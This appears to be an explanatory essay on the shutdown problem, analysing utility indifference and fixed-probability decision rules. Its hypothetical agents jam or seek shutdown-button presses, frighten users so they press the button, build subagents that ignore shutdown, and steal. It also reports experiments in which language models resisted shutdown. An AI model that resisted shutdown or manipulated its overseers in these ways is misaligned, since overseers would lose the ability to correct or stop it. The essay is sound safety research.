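# What goes wrong when an agent's decision rule holds one probability fixed

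## Shutdown buttons and what it means to hold a probability fixed

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that does useful work, stops when its overseers tell it to stop, and does nothing to influence whether they tell it to. Researchers usually study a toy version in which the overseers tell the agent to stop by pressing a single button. In one family of proposed designs, the agent's decision rule treats the probability of a press as a constant when comparing options, so no option scores better for making a press more or less likely. The idea is about a decade old and still current. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over how long they will run.

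In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem in the way most later work starts from. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the ordinary incentive to resist. Shutdown is a crude correction, so the button serves as a simple model for other corrections; they did not expect anyone to fit a real agent with one. A simple program stops when someone stops it. The problem arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building new agents that have no button.

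Their agent maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

E(U | a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

A bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5, and the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

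In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. Two utility functions describe what the agent should do. The ordinary goal, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and the button is there because U_N may contain mistakes. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. U_S is hard to write, because an agent halfway through a construction job could endanger people by letting go of all its heavy machinery at once, but the model assumes that someone has succeeded.

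Soares and colleagues want to combine the two goals in a way that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no reason to prevent a press, have no reason to cause one, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise maximise U_N. No proposal in the paper met all five. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter list (shut down when the button is pressed, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently). His theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

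Fixing the probability of a button press is one of several approaches. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns existing AI benchmarks into tests of how models respond to shutdown requests, also lists work on interruptibility, off-switch games and time-bounded objectives. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the underlying problem may be easier than the theory suggests, because an agent's goals might include human welfare, and staying switched on whatever the consequences would not serve those goals. Thorstad also argues that the experiments so far support only modest conclusions. In one of these experiments, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt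 telling them to comply cut that to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that telling three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

These findings are about language models, which nobody built by writing down a utility function, whereas the toy problem is about an agent that maximises expected utility. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the toy problem to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, and argues that someone who cannot solve the exercise will do no better once friction is included.

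### An agent that switches goals

In the first design most programmers think of, the agent uses U_N until someone presses the button, then switches to U_S. This fails once the agent can read and edit its own code. Until the switch, the agent ranks futures by U_N, and futures in which the switch happens rank badly, so it can improve its score by deleting the code that makes the switch.

A better version writes the switch into the utility function itself:

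U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S if somebody does.

An agent maximising this U has no reason to delete the switch, because it already uses U_S to score the world after a press. But it does have a reason to care whether the switch is pressed.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it carries on under U_N and 4 if it shuts down under U_S, and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't interfere. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Now suppose the agent can lower the probability of a press to 0.1 by jamming the button or reassuring the programmers, but doing so reduces U_N by 1. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent jams the button. It would still do so if jamming reduced U_N by anything up to about 2.7.

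If the figures are reversed, so that the agent expects 4 under U_N and 10 under U_S, leaving the button alone is again worth 7. Spending 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. This can be dangerous even though the agent only wants to be switched off, because an agent that cannot reach its own button has to get the programmers to press it, and doing something alarming is an effective way to do that.

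Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both results. For any action that lowers utility under U_N and makes a press less likely, the agent will take the action if the value of shutdown is low enough. Likewise, for any action that lowers utility under U_N and makes a press more likely, the agent will take it if the value of shutdown is high enough. In the example where the agent gets 10 under U_N and interfering lowers that by 1, the agent jams the button if shutdown is worth less than 7.75 and seeks the press if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone. If interfering lowers utility by only 0.1, this safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and a capable agent tends to lose little by interfering.

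That suggests setting the value of shutdown equal to the utility the agent expects under U_N. This is possible because stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. But the two values stay equal only while the agent's prospects don't change. If shutdown is worth 10 and a setback lowers the agent's expected utility under U_N from 10 to 6, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. If its expected utility instead rises to 15, it gains by preventing the press. To keep the two values equal, the rule must add a compensation and recalculate it as the agent's prospects change, which is the idea behind utility indifference.

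### Seeing a press and setting a press

Write B for the held variable, here whether someone presses the button. The expected utility of the goal-switching agent then splits into two terms:

E(U | a) = P(no press | a) × E(U_N | a, no press) + P(press | a) × E(U_S | a, press)

Jamming the button raised the total only by moving probability from the shutdown term to the ordinary term, since the expectation under U_N fell from 10 to 9. A designer might therefore replace the probabilities with constants, so that the agent can't raise its score by shifting them. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on each term, leaving the button alone still scores 7, while jamming it scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. In the reversed case, seeking the press scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, which is also worse than 7.

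There are still two expectations, though, one supposing that somebody presses the button and one supposing that nobody does. The agent can suppose either of these in two quite different ways.

A barometer shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses one as an example of correlation without causation, since a drop in air pressure both makes the needle fall and brings on a storm. Suppose the pressure drops on 20 days in 100 and the needle falls on exactly those days. Storms follow on 16 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who knows nothing about today should put the chance of a storm at 20 in 100. Someone who sees the needle fall should put it at 16 in 20, or 0.8. The second estimate comes from conditioning, which means discarding the days when the needle stayed up and finding the share of the remaining days that have storms.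 In symbols, P(storm | needle down) = P(storm and needle down) / P(needle down).

Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has learned nothing about the weather, and the chance of a storm stays at 0.2. This is an intervention, written do(needle down). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process as it was. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention breaks the arrows that point into the needle and keeps those that lead out of it, so a neighbour who glances at the dial will still take an umbrella. People seem to distinguish observing from intervening without training. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four learning experiments in which participants made different predictions depending on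 whether they believed that someone had merely observed an event or had brought it about.

The button resembles the needle, since people have reasons for pressing it. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and yields 10 under U_N without the fault and 0 with it. Suppose also that the overseers press exactly when they find a fault. If the agent conditions on no press, it considers only the cases where the plan is sound, and expects 10. If it instead supposes that something external has stopped the button from moving, it still includes the faulty cases, and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

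### Three rules that hold the press fixed

Most proposals in this field are variants of three formulas. In each, q(press) and q(no press) are fixed weights that add up to 1, and U_b is U_S if the button is pressed and U_N if it is not. The agent uses these weights to plan before it sees whether the button is pressed. Afterwards, it follows the goal that matches the button's state.

Constant weights on conditional expectations give

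V(a) = Σ q(b) × E(U_b | a, B = b)

A commenter on the blog post *Double indifference is better indifference* writes the rule this way to criticise it. This version is the closest to ordinary expected utility, because the two formulas agree for any action under which the true chance of a press equals q(press). Only the balance between the goals matters, so doubling the weight on a press relative to the weight on no press has the same effect as doubling U_S. With shutdown worth 4 and weights of one half, the faulty plan above scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

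Constant weights on interventions give

V(a) = Σ q(b) × E(U_b | a, do(B = b))

The same plan now scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Soares and colleagues point towards such a rule at the end of their paper, where they suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix a flaw in utility indifference, but they leave the details to later work. The designers don't have to choose the weights. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor take them from the agent's own policy. Their rule uses the probability of a press given what the agent in fact does, and holds it constant while comparing alternatives.

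Both formulas need an agent that can work out what would follow from a supposed press, and the interventional one needs a causal model as well. A rare random event does that job with hardware. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a hidden three-sided die, X. With a tiny probability ε it lands on n, and a concealed mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability it lands on s, and a mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its score is

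V(a) = E( q(no press) × 1(X = n) × U_N + q(press) × 1(X = s) × U_S | a )

where 1(X = n) equals 1 if the die lands on n and 0 if it does not. With ε at one in a thousand, 998 runs in every thousand count for nothing. In the two that do count, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference to whether it goes down. Nothing in the agent's surroundings influences the die, so learning that it landed on n and forcing it to land on n amount to the same thing, and the formula works out as ε times the interventional one. The faulty plan scores 0.006 instead of 6. Since ε shrinks every option's score alike, the agent ranks its options as before. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a similar device for a question-answering system, which earns a score only when a random event hides its answer from everyone.

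Each of these rules determines how much a press counts, but not which outcomes a press is correlated with. Suppose the programmers press the button half the time and the agent's plan fails half the time. They might press it on every failure and no success, on every success and no failure, or in any pattern in between. If success is worth 10 under U_N and failure 0, then E(U_N | no press) can be anywhere from 0 to 10 while the chance of a press stays at one half.

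An agent that plans with constant weights on conditional expectations gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, but it can still gain by making the press coincide with failure. For example, it could arrange for the button to go down whenever its lottery ticket loses. Such a reason to tie B to particular other events is a correlation incentive. Putting the weights on interventions instead removes this particular gain, because forcing the button up gives no evidence about whether the ticket won. An intervention cuts the button off from its causes in the agent's calculation, but in the world the overseers still press it for reasons. The agent has to plan around these people even though its rule treats their reasons as having no bearing on the button.

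## Agents that plan as if the button will never be pressed

Utility indifference compensates the agent so that shutting down and carrying on have equal value to it. The designers' utility function adds or subtracts whatever is needed to make the agent's utility after a press equal to the utility it expects from carrying on.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a detonator instead of an off switch. Someone sits in a room, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that plans to turn against people will first try to gain control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted an AI that would leave both alone because it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success. Taking over the detonator would then only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail.

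The designers can't simply write in the same number for both outcomes, because they don't know how much utility the AI would get from succeeding. (If they did, they would just set that number very low.) Armstrong's method works without this knowledge. It uses a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, to decide whether the explosives go off. They almost certainly do (X = 1), but there is a small chance that they don't (X = 0). Take all the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. The method finds the average utility of those with X = 1 and the average utility of those with X = 0, and shifts every world with X = 1 by the difference:

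v(world) = u(world) − average(X = 1) + average(X = 0)

Here u is the original utility function and v is the corrected one. The shift makes the two averages equal, and Armstrong proves that, until the measurement, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

The method compares only worlds with the same history because a single average over everything would stop working as soon as the agent learned something. Armstrong gives an example in the comments on his blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a backup copy or not. It values survival at 2, destruction with a backup also at 2, and destruction without one at 0. On average, survival is worth 2 and destruction 1, so a single correction adds 1 to destruction in both cases. If the AI discovers that it has no backup, it values destruction at 1 and survival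 at 2, so it wants to stop the explosion again. Separate corrections add 2 to destruction without a backup and nothing to destruction with one, so the AI stays indifferent whatever it finds out.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the method for agents that change their utility functions as they learn what to value, since such agents may otherwise have a reason to manipulate the learning.

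### The compensation formula

Soares and colleagues analysed a simpler variant with no chance event between the button and the agent, so that the compensation depends directly on whether somebody presses. If a is the agent's first action, its utility function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + C(a) if somebody does,

where the compensation is

C(a) = E(U_N | a, no press) − E(U_S | a, press)

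The first term gives the agent what it would have expected if the button had not been pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so it also loses its reason to cause a press.

The formula for what this agent maximises takes three steps. If nobody presses, the agent simply gets U_N:

E(U | a, no press) = E(U_N | a, no press)

If somebody presses, it gets U_S plus the compensation, and the two U_S terms cancel:

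E(U | a, press) = E(U_S | a, press) + E(U_N | a, no press) − E(U_S | a, press) = E(U_N | a, no press)

The overall expected utility is the average of these two results, weighted by how likely a press is. But the two results are the same, and the weights add up to 1, so the probabilities drop out:

E(U | a) = E(U_N | a, no press)

The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest expected utility under U_N, given that nobody presses the button. This is the rule that puts constant weights on conditional expectations, in the case where all the weight is on no press.

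The formula works only if the button might be pressed and might not be. If an action made a press certain, the agent would have no unpressed cases to average over, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. This is one reason Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement, since the agent can't discover that its probability is zero.

The rule does what its designers wanted in the earlier example where interfering lowers U_N from 10 to 9. Leaving the button alone scores 10, and jamming it or seeking a press scores 9, whatever the value of shutdown. The agent won't give up any utility under U_N to change the chance of a press. After a press, the agent shuts down properly, because the compensation depends only on its first action.

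A utility-indifferent agent can know that a button press is 95% likely and still plan as if it were certain not to happen. One commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested getting the same behaviour by editing the AI's beliefs, so that it gives zero probability to every world in which the measurement comes out as 1. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, but preferred to change the AI's values. An AI with edited beliefs would be certain of something false, and might work out that people had tampered with it and why.

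### Neglecting what happens after a press

Such plans can be bad even if the agent never interferes with the button. Thornley points out that agents of Armstrong's kind will make long-term investments even when they are extremely likely to shut down before the investments pay off. Suppose an agent can spend 5 now to receive 20 next year, but there is a 95% chance that the button will be pressed first and the agent will forfeit the payment. The agent considers only the cases without a press, so it expects a gain of 15. Under U_N, the investment loses 4 on average, because the agent has only a 5% chance of collecting the 20.

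The agent also has no reason to prepare for an orderly shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could write a version that brings the machines to a safe halt after a press, or a slightly cheaper version that ignores the button. Suppose the cheap version is worth 10 under U_N and −1,000 under U_S after a press, while the safe version is worth 9.99 and 0. The compensation for the cheap version is then 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which brings its total after a press to 10. The safe version totals 9.99, so the agent writes the version that ignores the button. Making the loss after a press a thousand times larger would not change this choice, because the compensation would grow by the same amount.

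Carey and Everitt also warn, in *Human Control* (2023), that utility-indifferent agents may build subagents that don't obey shutdown instructions. They prove that the method can produce an agent that obeys such instructions in a weak sense, but the proof requires four assumptions. The agent's plans must leave the human vigilant, shutdown must remain possible whatever the agent did earlier (including for any subagents), the agent must give every possible instruction some probability, and caution must have no downside. The second assumption excludes the building-site case by stipulation.

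### A lottery ticket and a button

The formula makes the agent careless about what happens after a press. It also gives the agent a reason to arrange presses, provided they happen at the right times.

Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning a prize worth 100 under U_N and is otherwise worth 0, so its expected value is 1. The agent could buy the ticket and build a device that presses the shutdown button if the ticket loses. It evaluates this plan by considering only the cases in which the button is not pressed, and in all of those the ticket has won, so it values the plan at 100. But the device doesn't affect the draw, so the plan's true value under U_N is still 1, minus whatever the ticket and device cost. The agent would turn down a safe project worth 90 to carry out this plan, and 99 times in 100 it would end up switched off with a losing ticket.

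The agent's arithmetic is correct. If shutting down is worth 4 under U_S, the compensation is 100 − 4 = 96, and the plan works out as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Utility before compensation | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket wins and the button stays up | 0.01 | 100 | none | 100 |
| The ticket loses and the device presses the button | 0.99 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The agent gets 100 in both rows because its compensation for a press depends on what it expects when there is no press, and the device guarantees a win in that case. Without the device, and with presses independent of the draw, the compensation would be 1 − 4 = −3 and both totals would be 1.

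The device doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it fails to press the button for one in a hundred losing tickets. Out of every 10,000 tickets, 100 win and 9,900 lose, and the device misses 99 of the losers. The button therefore stays unpressed for 199 tickets, of which 100 are winners, so the agent values the plan at about 50. In general, a device that fails one time in k multiplies the odds of winning by k in the agent's planning. With the same device, a one-in-a-million ticket for the same prize would be worth only about 0.01 to the agent, so the trick needs a much more reliable device when the prize is extremely unlikely.

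The agent doesn't have to build anything either if its overseers already press the button for good reasons. Take the earlier plan with a 20% chance of a serious fault, which the overseers always catch. An indifferent agent prefers it to a safe plan that yields 9 for certain, because it values the risky plan at 10 instead of 8. It would make the same choice if the chance of a fault were 90%. This agent gains less from avoiding faults when its overseers catch them more reliably.

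### How the argument developed

Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the lottery argument in 2010 in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. In his version, playing the lottery costs 1 with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%, so its expected value is 0, the same as not playing. He argued that someone indifferent to dying should play and commit to suicide after a loss, because the commitment raises the value of playing from 0 to 99. One reply was that dying never changes an indifferent agent's utility, so it can't be part of any trick. Christiano agreed that a player who has lost has no reason to die, but by then the player has already made the commitment.

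Christiano then tried to make the argument fit Armstrong's setup more closely. The AI builds a helper with instructions to play a lottery at 11pm and to try to destroy the AI if the helper loses. The AI avoids all news until midnight, when it learns whether anyone has tried to destroy it. If nobody has, the helper has probably won. Armstrong answered that his proposal makes the AI indifferent to the chance event X, not to whether somebody tries to destroy it. The helper can only trigger the detonator, after which X determines whether the explosives go off. By that time the helper has lost the lottery whatever the outcome of X, so the compensation can't include the winnings. Christiano accepted this.

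The variant that Soares and colleagues analysed five years later has no X. The compensation depends on the press itself, and a press can depend on a lottery. They found the flaw themselves and illustrated it with a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it plans as if the button will never be pressed and therefore as if the coin can't land tails. So it builds the arm. Alignment researchers call the extreme form of this behaviour an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

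Soares and colleagues note that an agent whose arm is too small to reach its own button may still commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people press the button for it.

The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to prevent presses that follow good news. Suppose its project has an even chance of producing a breakthrough worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. A breakthrough would alarm its overseers, and they would press the button. The agent considers only the cases without a press, which are all failures, so it values the project at 0. If it could persuade the overseers not to press, the project would be worth 5, so it would give up as much as 5 in value to persuade them. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially disastrous, since what counts as very good news under a mistaken U_N may be what people most need to stop.

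Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped write the 2015 paper, give a version without a lottery on the website of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. An imaginary computer scientist proposes one fix after another for the shutdown problem, and one of them is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. The AI then has a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that the user presses the button. Since the AI plans as if there will be no presses, it then also plans as if there will be no setbacks. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have seen this failure in some proposals, so they don't claim that every proposal must fail this way.

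Suppose a project is worth 10 if it goes smoothly and 4 if it suffers a setback, that setbacks happen 30% of the time, and that the user presses the button 10% of the time whatever happens. The agent values the project at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Now suppose it adopts a policy of frightening the user after a setback, which raises the chance of a press in those cases to 90%. Out of 100 projects, 63 now go smoothly with no press and only 3 suffer a setback with no press. The agent averages over these 66 and values the project at about 9.7. Setbacks are as common as before, and the overall chance of a press has risen from 10% to 34%.

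### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Critics object that this confuses producing good evidence with producing good outcomes. For example, someone might avoid a medical test because people who take it are more often ill, even though avoiding it wouldn't change their health. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

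Under causal decision theory, the main alternative, the person should take the test, because an action is evaluated by what it would bring about. But as Thornley points out, a causal agent won't necessarily leave the button alone. It can still manage the news in the shutdown problem, because doing so doesn't require it to treat its own choices as evidence.

As the coin and the arm show, giving the agent a causal theory of action doesn't help unless it also changes how the agent reasons about the button. An agent with a good causal model knows that building the arm won't affect the coin, which will land heads half the time, and that the arm will press the button on tails. Neither belief depends on treating the agent's choice as evidence of anything. But the compensation then makes the agent discard every case in which the button is pressed, and those include every case in which the coin lands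 tails. An evidential agent mistakes its own action for a way of influencing whatever the action is evidence of. Here the evidence is the state of the button, and the agent can choose what that state is evidence of.

### What the argument assumes

The lottery plan only works if the compensation averages over outcomes that are still unknown when the agent chooses its action. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent learns about both the coin and the button from a single observation, and the compensation depends only on the preceding action. The compensation for losing can therefore include the value of winning. If the designers calculated it at the moment of the press, when the ticket was already known to have lost, it would bring the agent up to what a loser can expect, which is 0, and the plan would be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, the same as the ticket alone. This difference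 doesn't show up in the three-step model because there is no moment between the draw and the press. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with many actions and observations would need a separate correction for every partial history.

The agent must also be able to commit itself. Once the ticket has lost, the agent expects 0 whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to bring about a press. It therefore has to build the device before the draw, or rewrite itself so that it will press the button after a loss. It must also settle on a policy of frightening the user beforehand, because once it has seen the setback, it gains nothing under the formula by following through. Christiano took this as evidence that indifference is unstable, because an indifferent agent free to modify itself would immediately remove its indifference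 to carry out the plan. In other words, the rule lacks reflective stability, the property that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its present decision rule. Armstrong had been more hopeful, because applying his correction a second time changes nothing, so an agent with a corrected utility function has no obvious reason to drop it. But he warned that this wasn't guaranteed, and that an agent that improves itself would need great care.

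Thornley, whose own proposal also gives agents some reason to manage the news, doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice. Committing in advance takes resources, and the way that takes the fewest will probably be out in the open, where people can notice and shut the agent down. These replies are weaker when the agent uses the compensation formula. In the lottery example, the device raises the plan's value from 1 to 100, so the resources it takes would have to be worth more than 99 to deter the agent. The prospect that people will notice and press the button won't deter an agent that ignores every case in which they do. People could still stop the plan by finding the device and dismantling it without pressing the button.

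Finally, the agent must be able to influence when presses happen. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman suggests building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button would take substantial physical resources. An agent that makes cars would rather spend those resources on cars, as long as interfering with the button brings no extra utility. Holtman acknowledges that the compensation in that design doesn't cancel a separate incentive, such as an arrangement under which more cars get made if the agent disables the button. A lottery plan creates such an incentive, and a large prize could be worth more to the agent than the resources needed to interfere.

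Holtman also describes a button that is hard to tamper with. People at a remote centre keep sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a secret key, and the agent treats the absence of these messages as a press. The agent can't forge permission, so it would struggle to prevent a press. It could cause one much more easily, by blocking the messages in any way. For the lottery plan, a device that cuts the connection when the ticket loses would be enough.

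## Fixed weights on both outcomes

Utility indifference makes an agent careless about shutdown because it puts all the weight on the case where nobody presses the button. The obvious repair is to give a press some weight too, as in the general rule with constant weights on conditional expectations. With w as the weight on no press, that rule becomes

V(a) = w × E(U_N | a, no press) + (1 − w) × E(U_S | a, press)

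This rule appears as "naive utility mixing" in the article on utility indifference from Arbital, a website of technical explanations, with w set at 0.75. With that weight, the agent on the building site no longer writes software that ignores the button, because that software scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −242.5, while the safe version scores about 7.5.

In an online discussion of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, one reader proposed that the agent should plan as if it will have to shut down with a fixed probability, and then follow whichever goal the button selects. Armstrong reached a similar rule by a different approach in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. He replaces the probability that the button is pressed given the agent's action with one that doesn't depend on the action. To get that probability, the method needs a background assumption about how the agent will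 behave. In effect, it uses two distributions over actions, one that the agent optimises and one that it does not change.

A commenter on the note objected that the background assumption may have little to do with how the agent actually behaves. Suppose the assumption is that the agent acts at random, and people would rarely bother to stop a machine acting at random. The weight on a press might then be 0.001. If checking the button carries a penalty of 0.1 and noticing a press is worth 10, the agent values checking at only 0.01, so it never checks. But if its actual behaviour leads people to press the button half the time, checking is worth 5.

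One suggested remedy was to recalculate the weights after every step, based on what the agent has done so far. An agent that had just done something alarming would then start to pay attention to the button. But the commenter doubted that this would be reflectively stable, because an agent that gives a press very little weight may want to rewrite itself so that the weight stays low.

### How far the score is from the truth

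The lottery trick works against fixed weights too, and the simplest case shows by how much. Suppose that one utility function U counts whether or not somebody presses the button, and let p be the true chance that nobody does, given the agent's action. The true expected utility is the agent's score with p in place of w, and subtracting it from the score gives

V(a) − E(U | a) = (w − p) × D

where D = E(U | a, no press) − E(U | a, press), the amount by which things go better when nobody presses.

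For the earlier ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100, and the device that presses the button after a loss, p = 0.01 and D = 100. With w = 0.5, the score is too high by 0.49 × 100 = 49, so the agent values the plan at 50 instead of its true value of 1.

There is an error only when both factors are nonzero, so the score is correct if w equals p or if presses have nothing to do with the draw, which makes D 0.

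The device could instead press the button when the ticket wins. Then p = 0.99 and D = −100, so the error is (−0.49) × (−100), which is 49 again. An agent with equal weights has no preference between a device that switches it off after a loss and one that switches it off after a win. With w = 0.75, it values the first device at 75 and the second at 25. Both devices inflate the agent's estimate by tying a win to a state of the button that the rule treats as more likely than it is.

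Arbital's article gives a version with higher stakes. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. With a fixed weight of 0.25 on a press, the agent then plans as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%. The article distinguishes this from a simpler failure, in which the agent seeks a press because U_S, unlike U_N, barely penalizes an asteroid strike. Fixed weights remove that motive but still give the agent a reason to make the strike coincide with a press.

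Correlation can pay even when the score is too low. In an example from Thornley, the held variable is how long the agent runs. A money-making agent is about to see the result of a coin toss, and can first build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. It faces these prospects:

| Result | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long run, earning $2 | 50% | 50% |
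| Short run, earning $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Long run, earning $5 | 10% | 40% |

The robot raises the agent's expected earnings in a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves them at $2 in a short run. With equal weights, the score rises from 2.25 to about 2.67, so the agent builds the robot. The true expected earnings are higher than these scores, at $2.30 without the robot and $3.20 with it. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown after good news even though it isn't overestimating anything.

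### Whether both expectations can rise

Ryan Carey, later a co-author of *Human Control*, raised the lottery objection in a comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* three years after Armstrong posted it. Carey argued that the lottery plan leaves the fixed weights unchanged and makes great outcomes almost certain whether or not there is a press.

The conclusion is right, but with a single utility function only one of the two expectations improves. The plan's true value is an average of the two, and the device leaves it at 1, so they can't both be above 1. Given no press, the agent expects 100. Given a press, it holds a losing ticket and expects 0, which is worse than without the device. It builds the device anyway because it weights the two cases equally, and a gain of 99 in one outweighs a loss of 1 in the other.

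An action that also changes p can raise both expectations while lowering the true value. Thornley describes an agent that can either earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will make another $100 either way. The probability that people shut it down before then is 1% if it earned the money legally and 99% if it stole.

| Choice | Total if shut down early | Total if not | True expected total | Score with equal weights |
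|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 | 51 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 | 52 |

Stealing is better by $1 in both columns, so the agent steals whatever the fixed weights are, without needing a lottery or a device. The formula gives an error of −49 for working and +49 for stealing, because p is on one side of w when the agent works and on the other side when it steals.

Decision theorists know this pattern from examples such as James Joyce's, which Thornley cites. A shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or smashed, the owner would rather not have paid. They should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley argues that when the agents in his proposal allow shutdown, they aren't making the same mistake as an owner who refuses to pay, because they have no preference between runs of different lengths.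 But the user whose bank balance is at stake does prefer $101 to $2, and Thornley accepts that the stealing is a downside of the rule.

### Two conditions that can't both hold

*An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* shows that, on one natural reading of both aims, no rule can ignore the probability of a press and still make sensible bets. The proof uses two conditions on an agent with a utility function U and an event it should be indifferent to. The weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer A to B if A is better supposing that the event happens and also better supposing that it doesn't. The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer whichever of A and B has the higher expected utility when both make the event equally likely.

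In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent pacifist who urges the king of the country he visits to surrender, so that country has only a 10% chance of winning.

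| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | True expected utility | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the sane pure bets condition favours betting on Southland over betting on Northland. But weak indifference ranks that plan below sending him to Southland and betting on Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins. If he goes to Southland, the sane pure bets condition favours betting on Northland. But weak indifference ranks that plan below sending him to Northland and betting on Northland. An agent that met both conditions would have to prefer each of these four plans to the one before it, and the first to the last.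 The same construction works for any utility function that isn't constant.

An agent with fixed weights always meets the weak indifference condition, so it must sometimes bet badly. With equal weights, it bets on the country it has just helped to lose. It would make similar mistakes with bets on its own shutdown. Suppose people press the button 99% of the time, and a bet wins 2 if they don't press it and loses 1 if they do. The bet loses 0.97 on average, but an agent with equal weights values it at +0.5 and accepts. With all the weight on no press, as in utility indifference, the agent would accept a bet that gains one paperclip if the button isn't pressed and loses a million if it is.

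One commenter suggested tossing a coin between the two plans with the sensible bets. Each country then wins half the time, and the agent wins its bet 90% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 whichever country wins. If the agent can score the coin toss as a single plan, the toss scores 0.8, although each of the two plans scores only 0.4. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser never gains by randomising. The toss helps here because the outcome of the war becomes evidence about which plan the agent carried out, and so about which side it backed. But the toss doesn't remove the circle among the four original plans.

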